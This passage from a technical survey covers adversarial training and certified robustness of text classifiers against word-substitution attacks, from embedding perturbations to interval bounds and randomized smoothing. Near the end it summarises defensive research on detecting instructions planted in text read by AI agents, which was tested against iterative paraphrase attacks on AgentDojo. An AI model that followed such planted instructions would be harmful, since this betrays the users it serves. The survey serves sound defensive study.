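Restricting the direction of the perturbations didn't make the training less useful for ordinary accuracy. On unaltered IMDB film reviews, the error rate was 7.05% without adversarial training, 6.12% with unrestricted perturbations and 6.08% with restricted ones. The restricted version also used a larger perturbation setting, 15 instead of 5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting direction. These error rates don't measure resistance to attack.

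### When robustness carries over to text

Let $R(x)$ be the relaxed region for a text $x$. If it contains the embeddings of every text in the perturbation set $B(x)$, then

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{v \in R(x)} L(\theta, v, y).$$

The region contains every allowed text, so its worst point is at least as bad for the classifier as the worst text. A classifier that is right everywhere in the region is therefore right on every allowed text.

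If the region leaves out even one allowed text, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the example's classifier predicts "positive" whenever the score is above 0.5. It is right everywhere in the ball of radius 0.1, where the score never falls below 0.86, but it gets "decent" wrong. If the region is too large, training can try to fix errors that no allowed text can cause. With a threshold of 0.27, for example, the classifier is right on all three words but wrong at some points in the ball of radius 0.54.

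The inequality also requires the true maximum over the region, and in a deep network PGD may miss it. The loss PGD reaches can be higher or lower than the loss of the worst allowed text. So even if the region contains every allowed text, a model that withstands PGD may still fail on one of them. Proving that it won't requires a method that calculates an upper bound on the loss across the whole region.

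*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method of embedding-space adversarial training, calls its adversary "strictly stronger than a more conventional text-based adversary" because it can change embeddings in ways that no text can. That reason is true, but a strictly stronger adversary must also be able to do everything the text-based one can. With exact maximization, this holds if the ball is large enough to contain the substitutions. In the three-word example, the adversary with a radius of 0.1 is weaker than one that can substitute "decent".

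The FreeLB ball limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the embedding numbers in the text. Ten substitutions that each move an embedding by 0.54 therefore need a radius of $0.54 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 1.71. But a ball of that size also lets the search move a single word's embedding by 1.71, which would take the score of "good" down to about −1.4. No single radius matches a set of texts in which many words may each move a limited distance.

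For eight standard language tasks, Zhu and colleagues' best radii were between 0.15 and 0.6 for the entire text. *SemRoDe* (2024), a study of defences against word substitution, describes the usual value of 0.5 as small compared with the shift caused by a single swap. That shift also varies between word pairs, which makes it hard to set a radius in advance. At the radii used in practice, the "strictly stronger" claim probably fails for most word substitutions. Zhu and colleagues kept the ball small to preserve meaning, and they cared mainly about accuracy on unaltered text. When Li and colleagues enlarged the ball in their comparison of defences, accuracy under TextFooler rose.

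A small ball does make PGD more dependable. Zhu and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points in a ball whose radius was 1% of the norm of the text's embeddings, and it reached almost the same loss each time. But that ball is too small to contain a typical token swap. If a text has 25 tokens whose embeddings all have length $r$, the norm of the whole text is $5r$, so the radius is $0.05r$. Replacing one token with another whose embedding has the same length but points 60 degrees away moves the text by $r$, which is 20 times the radius. The test therefore doesn't show that PGD is dependable in a ball large enough to contain such a swap.

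Enlarging the ball also brings in unwanted words, including antonyms. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, adds that a word has only one embedding for all its senses. So the neighbours of "fine" may include words for a penalty as well as words of praise.

With a good synonym list, the hull excludes many of these words, but its guarantee covers only that list. Li and colleagues tested Dong and colleagues' training method on news articles. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 39.0% when the defence used the attacker's synonyms and 28.2% when it used a different list.

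### Rounding back to real tokens

An attacker has to submit text, so they must turn a point found in embedding space back into a token. The simplest way is to round it to the nearest token. The attack strength lost in rounding is the rounding gap. In the ball of radius 0.1, the worst point is (0.93, −0.07), which rounds to the original word, "good". The score rises from 0.86 back to 1.0, so the attack achieves nothing. In the ball of radius 0.54, the worst point rounds to "decent", and the score rises only from 0.24 to 0.3.

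If a token's embedding is moved by less than half the distance to the nearest other token, it always rounds back to the original token. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured these distances for all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest two tokens were 0.030 apart, and the median distance to a nearest neighbour was 0.106. A change of less than 0.015 in every coordinate can therefore never produce a different token. They used perturbations of only 0.001 to 0.002, which they describe as a model of continuous attacks rather than word substitutions.

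*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) found that perturbations could change embeddings substantially without changing their nearest tokens. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) adds that a perturbation ball allows small changes at every position at once, whereas a token swap makes a large change at one position. A model may be sensitive to one kind of change and not the other.

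Larger perturbations can round to other tokens, but the resulting text may not keep their effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that optimized embeddings were often farther from real tokens than the attack could tolerate. When several positions are perturbed, their rounding errors can also interact, so a combination that worked before rounding may fail afterwards even if each embedding moved only a little.

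One remedy is to push the search towards single tokens before it ends. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which tested models that score reasoning steps, gradually increased a penalty on spreading weight over several tokens. Adding 50 optimized tokens raised one model's score from 0.287 to 0.352, but adding 100 lowered another's from 0.658 to 0.437, although the search was meant to raise it. The second model may be robust, or the search may have missed token sequences that would have worked.

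Even a successful conversion can fail when the text is tokenized again. For example, Guo and colleagues' attack might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed this way, with little effect on the results, which Guo and colleagues measured after retokenizing the text.

Adversarial training can skip the rounding, since the model can learn from the perturbed vectors directly. Dong and colleagues tested whether penalizing mixtures during the search, to stay closer to real words, still helps. They trained a convolutional network on film reviews and attacked it with PWWS, a greedy word-substitution method. Accuracy under attack was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with a penalty weight of 10. Under a genetic attack, the gain was smaller, from 75.1% to 78.2%, and increasing the weight to 15 reduced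 accuracy to 76.1%. They argue that too strong a penalty keeps the search from finding perturbations hard enough to be useful for training.

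## What does training on real word substitutions cost and gain?

The most direct way to train a text classifier against word substitutions is to attack its own training examples. Suppose a batch contains the review "Perfect performance by the actor", labeled "positive". The attack tries allowed synonyms and keeps the version that the current model gives the lowest probability of being "positive", say "Spotless performance by the actor". The training algorithm adds this version to the batch with the original label and updates the parameters to reduce the loss on both. If the model then classifies the "spotless" version correctly, the next attack on the same review needs different substitutions to succeed, perhaps "Flawless performance by the performer".

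Online augmentation generates new attack examples against the current model throughout training. Early studies of word substitution mostly used a shortcut, offline augmentation. They trained a model normally, attacked each training example once, and trained a new model on both the original and altered texts. In 2021, Ivgi and Berant compared the two approaches under the same rules. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by today's standards, but few experiments show the trade-off between computation and robustness as clearly.

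### The rules of the comparison

The experiments used the SST-2 film sentences, the IMDB film reviews and the BoolQ passages with yes/no questions. All models trained for three epochs (passes through the data). In online training, half of each batch was original texts and half was attacked ones. An attack could run the model at most 1,000 times per text during training and 2,000 times during testing.

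Each test text was attacked with both TextFooler's search and best-first search, and it counted as robust only if both failed. Ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB is therefore 41.2% under the combined attack, compared with 49.9% under best-first search alone.

Ivgi and Berant didn't use TextFooler's own substitution rules because these often changed the correct answer. For example, "compelling" became "unconvincing" in a positive sentence, and "unwise" became "sensible" in a negative one.

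The researchers' own filters were stricter. A synonym had to keep the meaning of the 15 words around it similar, with a score of at least 0.7 from an encoder network. It could also raise the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds the text, by at most about 25%. In BoolQ, an attack could change only the passage, and it could not change any important word that also appeared in the question. The researchers computed the allowed synonyms once, before training, so the filters didn't slow down the attacks.

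They then asked 25 graduate students in language processing to classify 250 texts in three versions: the original, one with random allowed swaps, and one altered by best-first search. No student saw two versions of the same text.

| Dataset | Original | Random swaps | Best-first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

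Random swaps hardly affected the students' accuracy. The attacked texts were somewhat harder, especially in BoolQ, where accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. The search probably found the few swaps that change or obscure the answer, so some of the model's remaining failures on BoolQ may not be real errors. The sample of 100 BoolQ texts is too small to estimate how many.

### Robustness and training time

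The table shows accuracy under attack and training time as a multiple of ordinary training time. It includes FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings instead of words, for comparison.

| Training method | SST-2 | Time | IMDB | Time | BoolQ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 1 | 41.2% | 1 | 50.0% | 1 |
| FreeLB | 82.1% | 1.8 | 62.5% | 1.8 | 55.8% | 3.9 |
| Offline, 1 random text per example | 83.5% | 1.9 | 50.3% | 1.5 | 52.2% | 2.1 |
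| Offline, 8 random texts | 83.3% | 5.4 | 60.9% | 8.0 | 61.3% | 9.3 |
| Offline, 12 random texts | 84.2% | 6.3 | 60.1% | 11.5 | 63.0% | 13.2 |
| Offline, TextFooler search | 83.5% | 3.0 | 49.0% | 56.1 | 61.5% | 8.6 |
| Offline, best-first search | 84.6% | 5.4 | 54.3% | 60.0 | 62.3% | 63.2 |
| Online, TextFooler search | 84.0% | 3.9 | 67.4% | 58.0 | 65.3% | 28.1 |
| Online, worst of 1,000 random texts | 84.9% | 14.8 | 68.5% | 249.3 | 66.0% | 280.4 |
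| Online, best-first search | 85.3% | 21.1 | 78.9% | 270.7 | 68.7% | 215.9 |

Online best-first training gave the best result on every dataset. On IMDB it nearly doubled accuracy under attack, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.2%. Clean accuracy also rose on BoolQ, from 84.5% to 86.5%, and stayed about the same on SST-2. The drawback is training time. If ordinary training on IMDB takes an hour, FreeLB takes less than two hours, training with eight random texts per example takes eight hours, and online best-first training takes more than 11 days.

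Nearly all of this time goes into running the model during the attacks. Training on one text takes roughly as much computation as running the model on it three times, so 1,000 extra runs per text should make training a little over 300 times slower. The online method that always uses its full budget on long texts made training 249 and 280 times slower, roughly in line with this estimate. Attacks on SST-2 take much less computation because its sentences have only about 28 allowed versions on average.

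That small number also lets an online attack check nearly every version of a typical SST-2 training sentence. Even so, accuracy under attack ended 6.4 points below clean accuracy. A better search could hardly close this gap. It probably arises because robustness learned on the training sentences doesn't fully carry over to new ones.

For long texts, attacking the current model was a better use of computation than running a stronger search against an old one. On IMDB, online training with TextFooler's weaker search took about as long as offline training with best-first search, but reached 67.4% compared with 54.3%. On BoolQ, online training was 3 points better in less than half the time.

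The robustness also carried over to a different search. Under a genetic attack not used in training, the model trained online with best-first search was 81.9% accurate on IMDB, compared with 54.1% for ordinary BERT. Offline training with TextFooler gave much narrower robustness, raising accuracy by 7.3 points under TextFooler's search but only 2.6 under best-first search. All these attacks drew on the same synonym lists, so the results don't measure robustness to other kinds of edits.

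Several of the table entries that took the most compute, including online best-first training on IMDB and BoolQ, come from a single run. For entries with repeated runs, the standard deviation of accuracy under attack was at most 2.1 points. The large gaps on IMDB are therefore reliable, but differences of about a point could be noise.

### Why random texts can beat a careful attack

On IMDB, adding eight random texts per example worked better than adding one text found by best-first search (60.9% against 54.3%) and took less than a seventh of the time. The better result is surprising because the random texts weren't chosen to be difficult.

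The advantage of random texts seems to come from their number. Training on one random text per example gave only 50.3%, so one text from a best-first search is more useful than one random text. But random texts can be made without running the model, and eight of them show it many more of the possible swaps. In a related test, Ivgi and Berant added only the most damaging of 1,000 random texts for each review. That model scored 52.9% when attacked with best-first search alone, while the model trained on eight unselected texts scored 60.9% against two attacks.

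An offline attack also targets a model that the researchers then discard. The new model learns to handle the old model's weaknesses but may have others that the training examples don't cover.

Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of offline search "seems misguided". Their evidence is strong on IMDB and weaker elsewhere. On BoolQ, 12 random texts were only 0.7 points ahead of offline best-first search, which is within the noise, and eight were about equal to offline TextFooler in both accuracy and time. On SST-2, offline best-first search was slightly ahead. Increasing the number of random texts from eight to 12 brought no improvement on IMDB.

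### A2T: a cheaper attack, used less often

A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", is a compromise between the offline and online methods. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained each model normally for one epoch and then attacked it before each of three further epochs. Each time, they collected successful attacks until these equalled 20% of the training set. In a test on IMDB with percentages up to 100%, 20% produced the most robust model.

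They also made the attack itself faster. TextFooler's ranking by deletion takes one run of the model per word, but A2T gets the whole ranking from one forward and one backward pass. It scores word $i$ by adding up the absolute values of the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's embedding $e_i$:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1.$$

A word scores high if a small change to its embedding would change the loss a lot. The attack tries real synonyms for the highest-scoring words first, so the gradient only determines the order in which it tries words. A2T also uses a version of DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, to check whether a sentence has kept its meaning. This model needs about a tenth of the memory of the large encoder it replaces.

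TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. The new ranking reduced this to 8,760 seconds, and the complete A2T attack took 5,988.

These times cover only the attack, but they give a rough idea of how long training takes. Yoo and Qi's IMDB training set has 20,000 reviews, and each epoch needs 4,000 successful attacks. The attack succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews against ordinary BERT. At that rate, preparing the first adversarial epoch would take about 9,300 attempts, or more than 15 hours at the measured speed. Preparation then takes longer as the model improves. At the final success rate of 12.7%, attacking the entire training set would yield only about 2,500 examples, fewer than the 4,000 needed.

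The next table shows how A2T changed BERT's clean accuracy and the success rates of three attacks. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and SNLI contains sentence pairs that the model classifies by whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | A2T attack | TextFooler | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% → 94.5% | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 43.8% → 16.5% |
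| MR | 85.4% → 85.6% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 81.6% → 73.2% |
| Yelp | 96.3% → 96.7% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 40.3% → 26.4% |
| SNLI | 90.3% → 90.2% | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

A2T training defended well against the A2T attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It substantially reduced TextFooler's success only on IMDB, and on Yelp TextFooler succeeded slightly more often. TextFooler's looser rules allow word swaps that A2T never used in training, including some that change the correct answer.

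Another of Yoo and Qi's tests shows that attack examples made against one model can make another look more robust than it is. The A2T model correctly classified 94% of the altered IMDB texts with which TextFooler had fooled ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T model directly, it succeeded 66% of the time.

A variant of A2T took its replacement words from BERT's predictions instead of a synonym list. Clean accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi attribute this to BERT proposing words that are likely in the context, whether or not they keep the meaning. "The food was good" and "The food was bad" are both natural sentences, but training on the second with the first one's label would harm the model.

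### Rare words and frequency-based training

If researchers knew in advance which swaps were likely to be harmful, they could skip much of the search. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, found that successful attacks usually make the wording rarer. They ran six word-substitution attacks on three types of classifier and counted how often each text's words occurred in the training data. In 91% of the successful attacks, the altered text had a lower average word frequency than the original. For pairs of neighbouring words, the figure was 93.5%.

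Counting pairs of adjacent words can help detect substitutions that counting single words would not. In one example, an attack changed "impressed" to "stunning" in the phrase "will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" was the more common word in the training data, appearing 22 times to 6 for "impressed". But "be impressed" appeared once and "impressed by" four times, while "be stunning" and "stunning by" never appeared.

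The high percentages don't prove that rarity causes the errors. Most words in an ordinary text are common, so even a random synonym will often be rarer. In a more convincing second experiment, Lu and colleagues made two random sets of swaps for each IMDB test review, one that lowered word frequency and one that raised it, without attacking the model. Models were less accurate on the versions with rarer words, probably because they had seen too few examples of such wording to learn from.

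The researchers then used frequency to guide training. They worked with mixtures of synonym embeddings, as in the convex hull methods, so the model didn't train on real substitutions. Normally, the gradient of the loss determines which synonyms get more weight in the mixture. Lu and colleagues replaced it with a count. For synonym $s_j$ at position $i$, the change in weight is

$$\Delta w_j = -\alpha \,\big\lVert \phi(x_{i-1}, s_j) + \phi(s_j, x_{i+1}) \big\rVert,$$

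where $\phi$ is the number of times a pair has occurred, $\alpha$ is the step size and the bars stand for rescaling the counts. Synonyms that form common pairs with their neighbours lose weight relative to those that form rare pairs.

On IMDB, the average accuracy across three models and three attacks was 10.7% after ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient and 69.3% with pair counts. On AG News, a collection of news items, the figures were 59.1%, 86.1% and 85.5%. Simple counts can therefore replace the gradient with almost no loss of robustness. One small network also kept more of its clean accuracy on IMDB with pair counts (87.6%) than with the gradient (83.8%).

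This version saves little computation because the algorithm still runs the model forwards and backwards on every mixture to update the model's parameters. The saving could be larger with real text. In an experiment on AG News, Lu and colleagues added real texts with rarer wording to the training set before training. Judging rarity by pairs of words worked better than judging it by single words or longer sequences. Like random sampling, this method requires no attack on the model.

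### Rewrites by language models

In 2026, researchers trained text classifiers on whole passages rewritten by large language models. Much of this work concerns detectors of machine-written text, for which labels are easier to preserve. A machine-written essay is still machine-written after a model rewrites it, even if its meaning changes, whereas rewriting a film review can change the sentiment that its label records.

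Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained a detector of machine-written text on rewrites generated during training. At each step, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rewrites a training text to look more human. Its prompt includes the text collected so far that a second classifier, trained to imitate the detector, rates most human-like and most machine-like. The detector then trains on both the original and the rewrite. Each rewrite takes one query to the detector, compared with up to 1,000 in Ivgi and Berant's search.

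With training sets of 32 to 256 texts, the average success rate of four attacks was 21.4% against an ordinary RoBERTa detector and 10.0% against the new one. When the prompt contained no example texts, the average was 23.5%, slightly higher than for the ordinary detector, but the effect varied by dataset. These unguided rewrites reduced attack success on three of the four datasets, but on the fourth, with 256 training texts, they raised it from 28.5% to 61.7%. The ordinary detector's average excludes two settings on the fourth dataset in which it was too inaccurate to test.

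The test attacks were fixed procedures, such as translating a text into German and back, and didn't search for the detector's weaknesses. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than 10% of the time.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that looks for instructions an attacker has planted in text read by an AI agent, and removes the suspicious sentences. For each planted instruction, a DeepSeek language model wrote up to 21 paraphrases in advance, without feedback from the detector. The paper compares this with perturbing the sentence embeddings by a single gradient step in every batch, which needs much less computation.

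A stronger opponent, a Gemini model, attacked both detectors by rewriting each instruction over six rounds and learning from the outcome each time. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time against the original detector, and the agent completed 57.6% of its tasks when there was no attack.

| Weight of attack examples in training | Paraphrases: attack success | Paraphrases: tasks completed | Embeddings: attack success | Embeddings: tasks completed |
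|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 50.5% | 4.2% | 49.4% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 44.0% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 24.6% | 1.9% | 44.0% |

These detectors became less useful on ordinary inputs as they became more robust, unlike the synonym-trained classifiers of 2021. Giving the paraphrases a weight of 10% stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before.

Language models have probably reduced the computation needed to generate attack examples. The computation in a run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By that measure, running BERT 1,000 times on a 300-token review takes about seven times as much computation as having a 3-billion-parameter model read 1,200 tokens and write 300. The saving in time is smaller because the larger model writes one token at a time. Duan and colleagues still list the added training time and computation as a limitation.

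Training on rewrites also doesn't search for the worst case, and its benefits are less dependable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports weak and inconsistent gains from paraphrase training, which sometimes made models that rerank search results less robust. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one gradient step on the embeddings gave nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness as rewrites, with less compute and without generating any text.

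## Can a classifier be trained against all synonym combinations at once?

An attack run during training produces one adversarial text at a time, so the trained model may still fail on a combination of synonyms that no attack tried. A film review has too many combinations to try them all, so several training methods treat them as one region and try to limit how badly the model can perform anywhere inside it.

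Some of these methods provide certified robustness, a proof that no text in the perturbation set changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It can understate true robust accuracy, because a proof may fail even when no text in the set changes the prediction. Accuracy under attack can overstate true robust accuracy, so the true value lies between the two.

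If the attacker may change only a few words, we can prove that a classifier is robust on a text by checking that it classifies every altered version correctly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that, under this limit, the number of versions grows only polynomially with the length of the text. A text with 40 replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 160 versions with one swap, 12,640 with up to two and 644,960 with up to three. Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word, which requires a different kind of proof.

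### Passing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every number inside a network. Researchers first used it on image classifiers. In 2019, Jia and colleagues adapted it to text, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

In the earlier example, "good" is at (1, 0), "fine" at (0.6, 0.3) and "decent" at (0.5, −0.2). If the positive score is now the first coordinate minus the second, the words score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.7, so "fine" is the worst choice. The smallest box around them runs from 0.5 to 1 on the first coordinate and from −0.2 to 0.3 on the second. The lowest score in the box is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, at the corner (0.5, 0.3), where there is no word.

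This bound is valid but slightly pessimistic. If the classifier predicts "positive" for scores above 0.15, the bound proves that all three words are safe. With a threshold of 0.25, the proof fails even though every word still scores above it.

A real network repeats this calculation at each layer. If the inputs to a linear layer lie between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the lowest possible value of output $i$ is

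$$\ell_i^{\text{new}} = b_i + \sum_j \left( \max(W_{ij},0)\,\ell_j + \min(W_{ij},0)\,u_j \right),$$

where $W$ holds the layer's weights and $b$ its constants. Positive weights take the low end of each input and negative weights take the high end. Swapping the two ends gives the highest value. The common ReLU step, which turns negative numbers into zero, never falls as its input rises, so the method simply applies it to both ends. The proof succeeds if the lowest score for the correct class is above the highest score for every other class.

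Training uses the same bounds. They give an upper limit $\overline{L}$ on the loss of every allowed text, and Jia and colleagues minimized a mixture of this limit and the ordinary loss:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\,\overline{L}(\theta,x,y).$$

This replaces the inner maximization with a formula that needs no search. It also tightens the bounds, since the network learns weights for which they work well. Jia and colleagues started with tiny boxes and enlarged them during training; skipping this step lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. They also trained a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit neatly into a box. Without it, certified accuracy never rose above 52.2% on their development data.

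The table gives their results on IMDB reviews and on SNLI sentence pairs, where the attacker could change only the second sentence. The bag-of-words model adds up the word vectors, so it ignores word order.

| Data and model | Training | Genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Random synonyms added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
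| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Random synonyms added | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |

On the IMDB reviews tested, the true robust accuracy of the interval-trained network is between 74.2% and 75.0%, an unusually narrow range for this field. For the network trained on random synonyms, the same two measurements show only that it is between 0.3% and 35.2%.

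An epoch of interval training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one, while online search can take hundreds of times as long. Checking 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack. But interval training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The IMDB network reached only 86% on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help.

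Dong and colleagues tested a much cruder method, which gives all words linked by chains of synonyms one shared embedding. Its accuracy on IMDB was 71.3% both with and without an attack. Interval training's guarantee covers 74.2% of reviews, only about three percentage points more, although its clean accuracy is ten points higher.

### Limiting the number of swaps

A box around every word allows all the words to change at once. If the attacker is allowed only three swaps, most of that region consists of inputs the attacker can't produce, so Huang and colleagues used a tighter shape.

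They started with every text that differs from the original by one swap. Let $x$ be the original text's vector and $d_m$ the displacement that swap $m$ causes. For up to $\delta$ swaps, they took the convex hull of $x$ and the points $x + \delta d_m$. This hull contains every allowed text. For example, a text with two swaps is the midpoint of two corners:

$$x + d_1 + d_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 2d_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 2d_2).$$

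The method passes each corner through the first layer and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers. The number of corners grows with the number of single swaps, not with the number of combinations.

Huang and colleagues tested a shallow convolutional network on sentences from film reviews, with up to three synonym swaps. No sentence had more than 5,136 versions, so they could run the model on every version and measure true robust accuracy. It was 69.8% after ordinary training, 74.6% after adversarial training with HotFlip and 76.5% after interval training. Clean accuracy, in the same order, was 84.8%, 85.0% and 81.7%.

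On short sentences with few synonyms, interval training had about two points more robust accuracy than adversarial training but about three points less clean accuracy, which is a poor trade-off for many uses. Its advantage was much larger for keyboard typos, which allow far more versions of each sentence. The exhaustive check also found failures that HotFlip had missed. For example, one prediction flipped from positive to negative when "too rarely provides" was changed to "too rarely gives".

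### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds are computed as if the numbers in a layer could vary independently. Suppose a network computes $a - b$ and $a + b$ from the two coordinates of a word, then adds the results. The output is always $2a$, so the lowest score among the three words is 1.0, for "decent". The intervals give minimums of 0.2 for $a - b$ and 0.3 for $a + b$, which add up to only 0.5. The first minimum requires $b = 0.3$ and the second requires $b = -0.2$, but $b$ can't have both values at once.

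The error compounds when a linear network alternates between sums and differences in this way. Each pair of layers doubles the width of the intervals relative to the true range, so after 12 layers they are 64 times as wide as that range. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports this exponential growth in practice, and its test of interval bounds on BERT produced no usable certificate. Jia and colleagues saw a milder effect in an LSTM, which has long chains of calculation because it reads a text word by word. The LSTM's certified accuracy on IMDB was 63.0%, 11 points below the convolutional network's.

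One way to reduce the slack is to bound each hidden value by linear functions of the input instead of by fixed numbers. In the example, the $b$ terms then cancel and the bound is exactly 1.0. In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues used linear bounds to build a robustness verification method for transformers. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* describes it as the first such method. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different words, is hard to bound because it multiplies uncertain quantities.

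Shi and colleagues' certificates cover small shifts in a word's embedding rather than a list of synonyms. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses the same setup and searches for the largest radius within which no shift changes the prediction. Such a certificate covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding falls inside that radius. Research on tighter bounds was continuing in November 2026, when *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* appeared.

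### Training inside the convex hull

The convex hull of a word's synonyms is smaller than the box around them, but its shape is hard to pass through a network. Dong and colleagues gave up the proof and searched the hull with gradients instead. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination or ASCC, adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ that mix the synonyms of word $i$. It penalizes spread-out mixtures by their entropy,

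$$H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}.$$

An even mixture of two words has an entropy of 0.69, and a mixture of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20. After ten steps, the model trains to label the original text correctly and to make nearly the same prediction for the mixture.

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble also searches a hull, but widens it to include the synonyms of each synonym. It does this because the trained model makes predictions by drawing random mixtures of each input word and its synonyms, 16 in the main experiments, and combining the results. If an attacker has replaced "good" with "decent", these mixtures contain the synonyms of "decent", some of which may not be synonyms of "good". Training on the wider hull prepares the model for them. In one test on IMDB, accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.4% with the wider hull and 30.4% without it.

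Both papers compared their method with interval training on IMDB. The table shows the results for convolutional networks.

| Source of the results | Training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Interval bounds | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Dong and colleagues | ASCC | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| Dirichlet paper | Interval bounds | 79.6% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
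| Dirichlet paper | Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 87.9% | 81.2% | 82.3% |

The PWWS figures for interval training differ by almost 7 points between the papers, so the two hull methods can't be ranked from this table. Each did better than interval training in its own tests, and the Dirichlet method kept much more clean accuracy. But unlike interval training, neither hull method provides a certificate. The genetic attack in the table uses a language model to reject unlikely words, which removes about 65% of the candidates. Without that filter, the Dirichlet model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.5%.

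Hull training also works on BERT, where interval bounds fail. ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under a genetic attack on IMDB from 16.4% to 70.2%, though clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. On SNLI, the Dirichlet method raised BERT's accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6%, and clean accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.3%.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from an ASCC model, froze them and trained a new LSTM on IMDB in the ordinary way. It scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard vectors. ASCC updates the vectors of a word's synonyms together, so any network that uses these vectors probably receives more similar inputs for synonyms.

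### Voting over random synonyms

Randomized smoothing provides a proof of robustness without analyzing the network's internals. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted it from image classification to word substitution. Its classifier makes many random copies of a text by replacing words with related ones, runs an ordinary model on each copy and returns the most common prediction.

Voting can work because harmful combinations are rare, even when attackers can find them easily. Yang and colleagues could fool BERT on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90% of the regions they sampled, BERT had more than a 90% chance of withstanding random substitutions.

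The proof compares the random copies of the original text with those of an altered text. Each word has a replacement set from which the method draws at random. Let $q_i$ be the smallest fraction of word $i$'s replacement set that it shares with any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, a random copy of the original could also have come from the altered text with probability at least $\prod_i q_i$. The model may do anything on the remaining copies, so the vote for any class can change by at most

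$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

The correct class may lose as much as $q_X$ and the runner-up may gain as much, so the prediction is safe if the correct class leads by more than $2q_X$.

Suppose that "perfect" and "actor" are the only replaceable words in "Perfect performance by the actor", with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.95. The product of the overlaps is 0.855, so each vote share can move by at most 0.145. If the classifier labels 80% of the random copies "positive" and 20% "negative", the lead is 0.60. The lead can shrink by at most twice 0.145, or 0.29, so no allowed substitution can change the result.

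The condition is much stricter for long texts. With 97 replaceable words, roughly the average that Ivgi and Berant found in IMDB reviews, the typical overlap has to be above 99.3% for any lead to be large enough. Ye and colleagues get such high overlaps by linking words through chains of synonyms. If a linked group has no more than 100 words, every member uses the whole group as its replacement set, so the overlap is complete and the vote can't depend on which member the attacker chose, much as if the words shared one embedding. In larger groups, each word uses the 100 members most similar to it.

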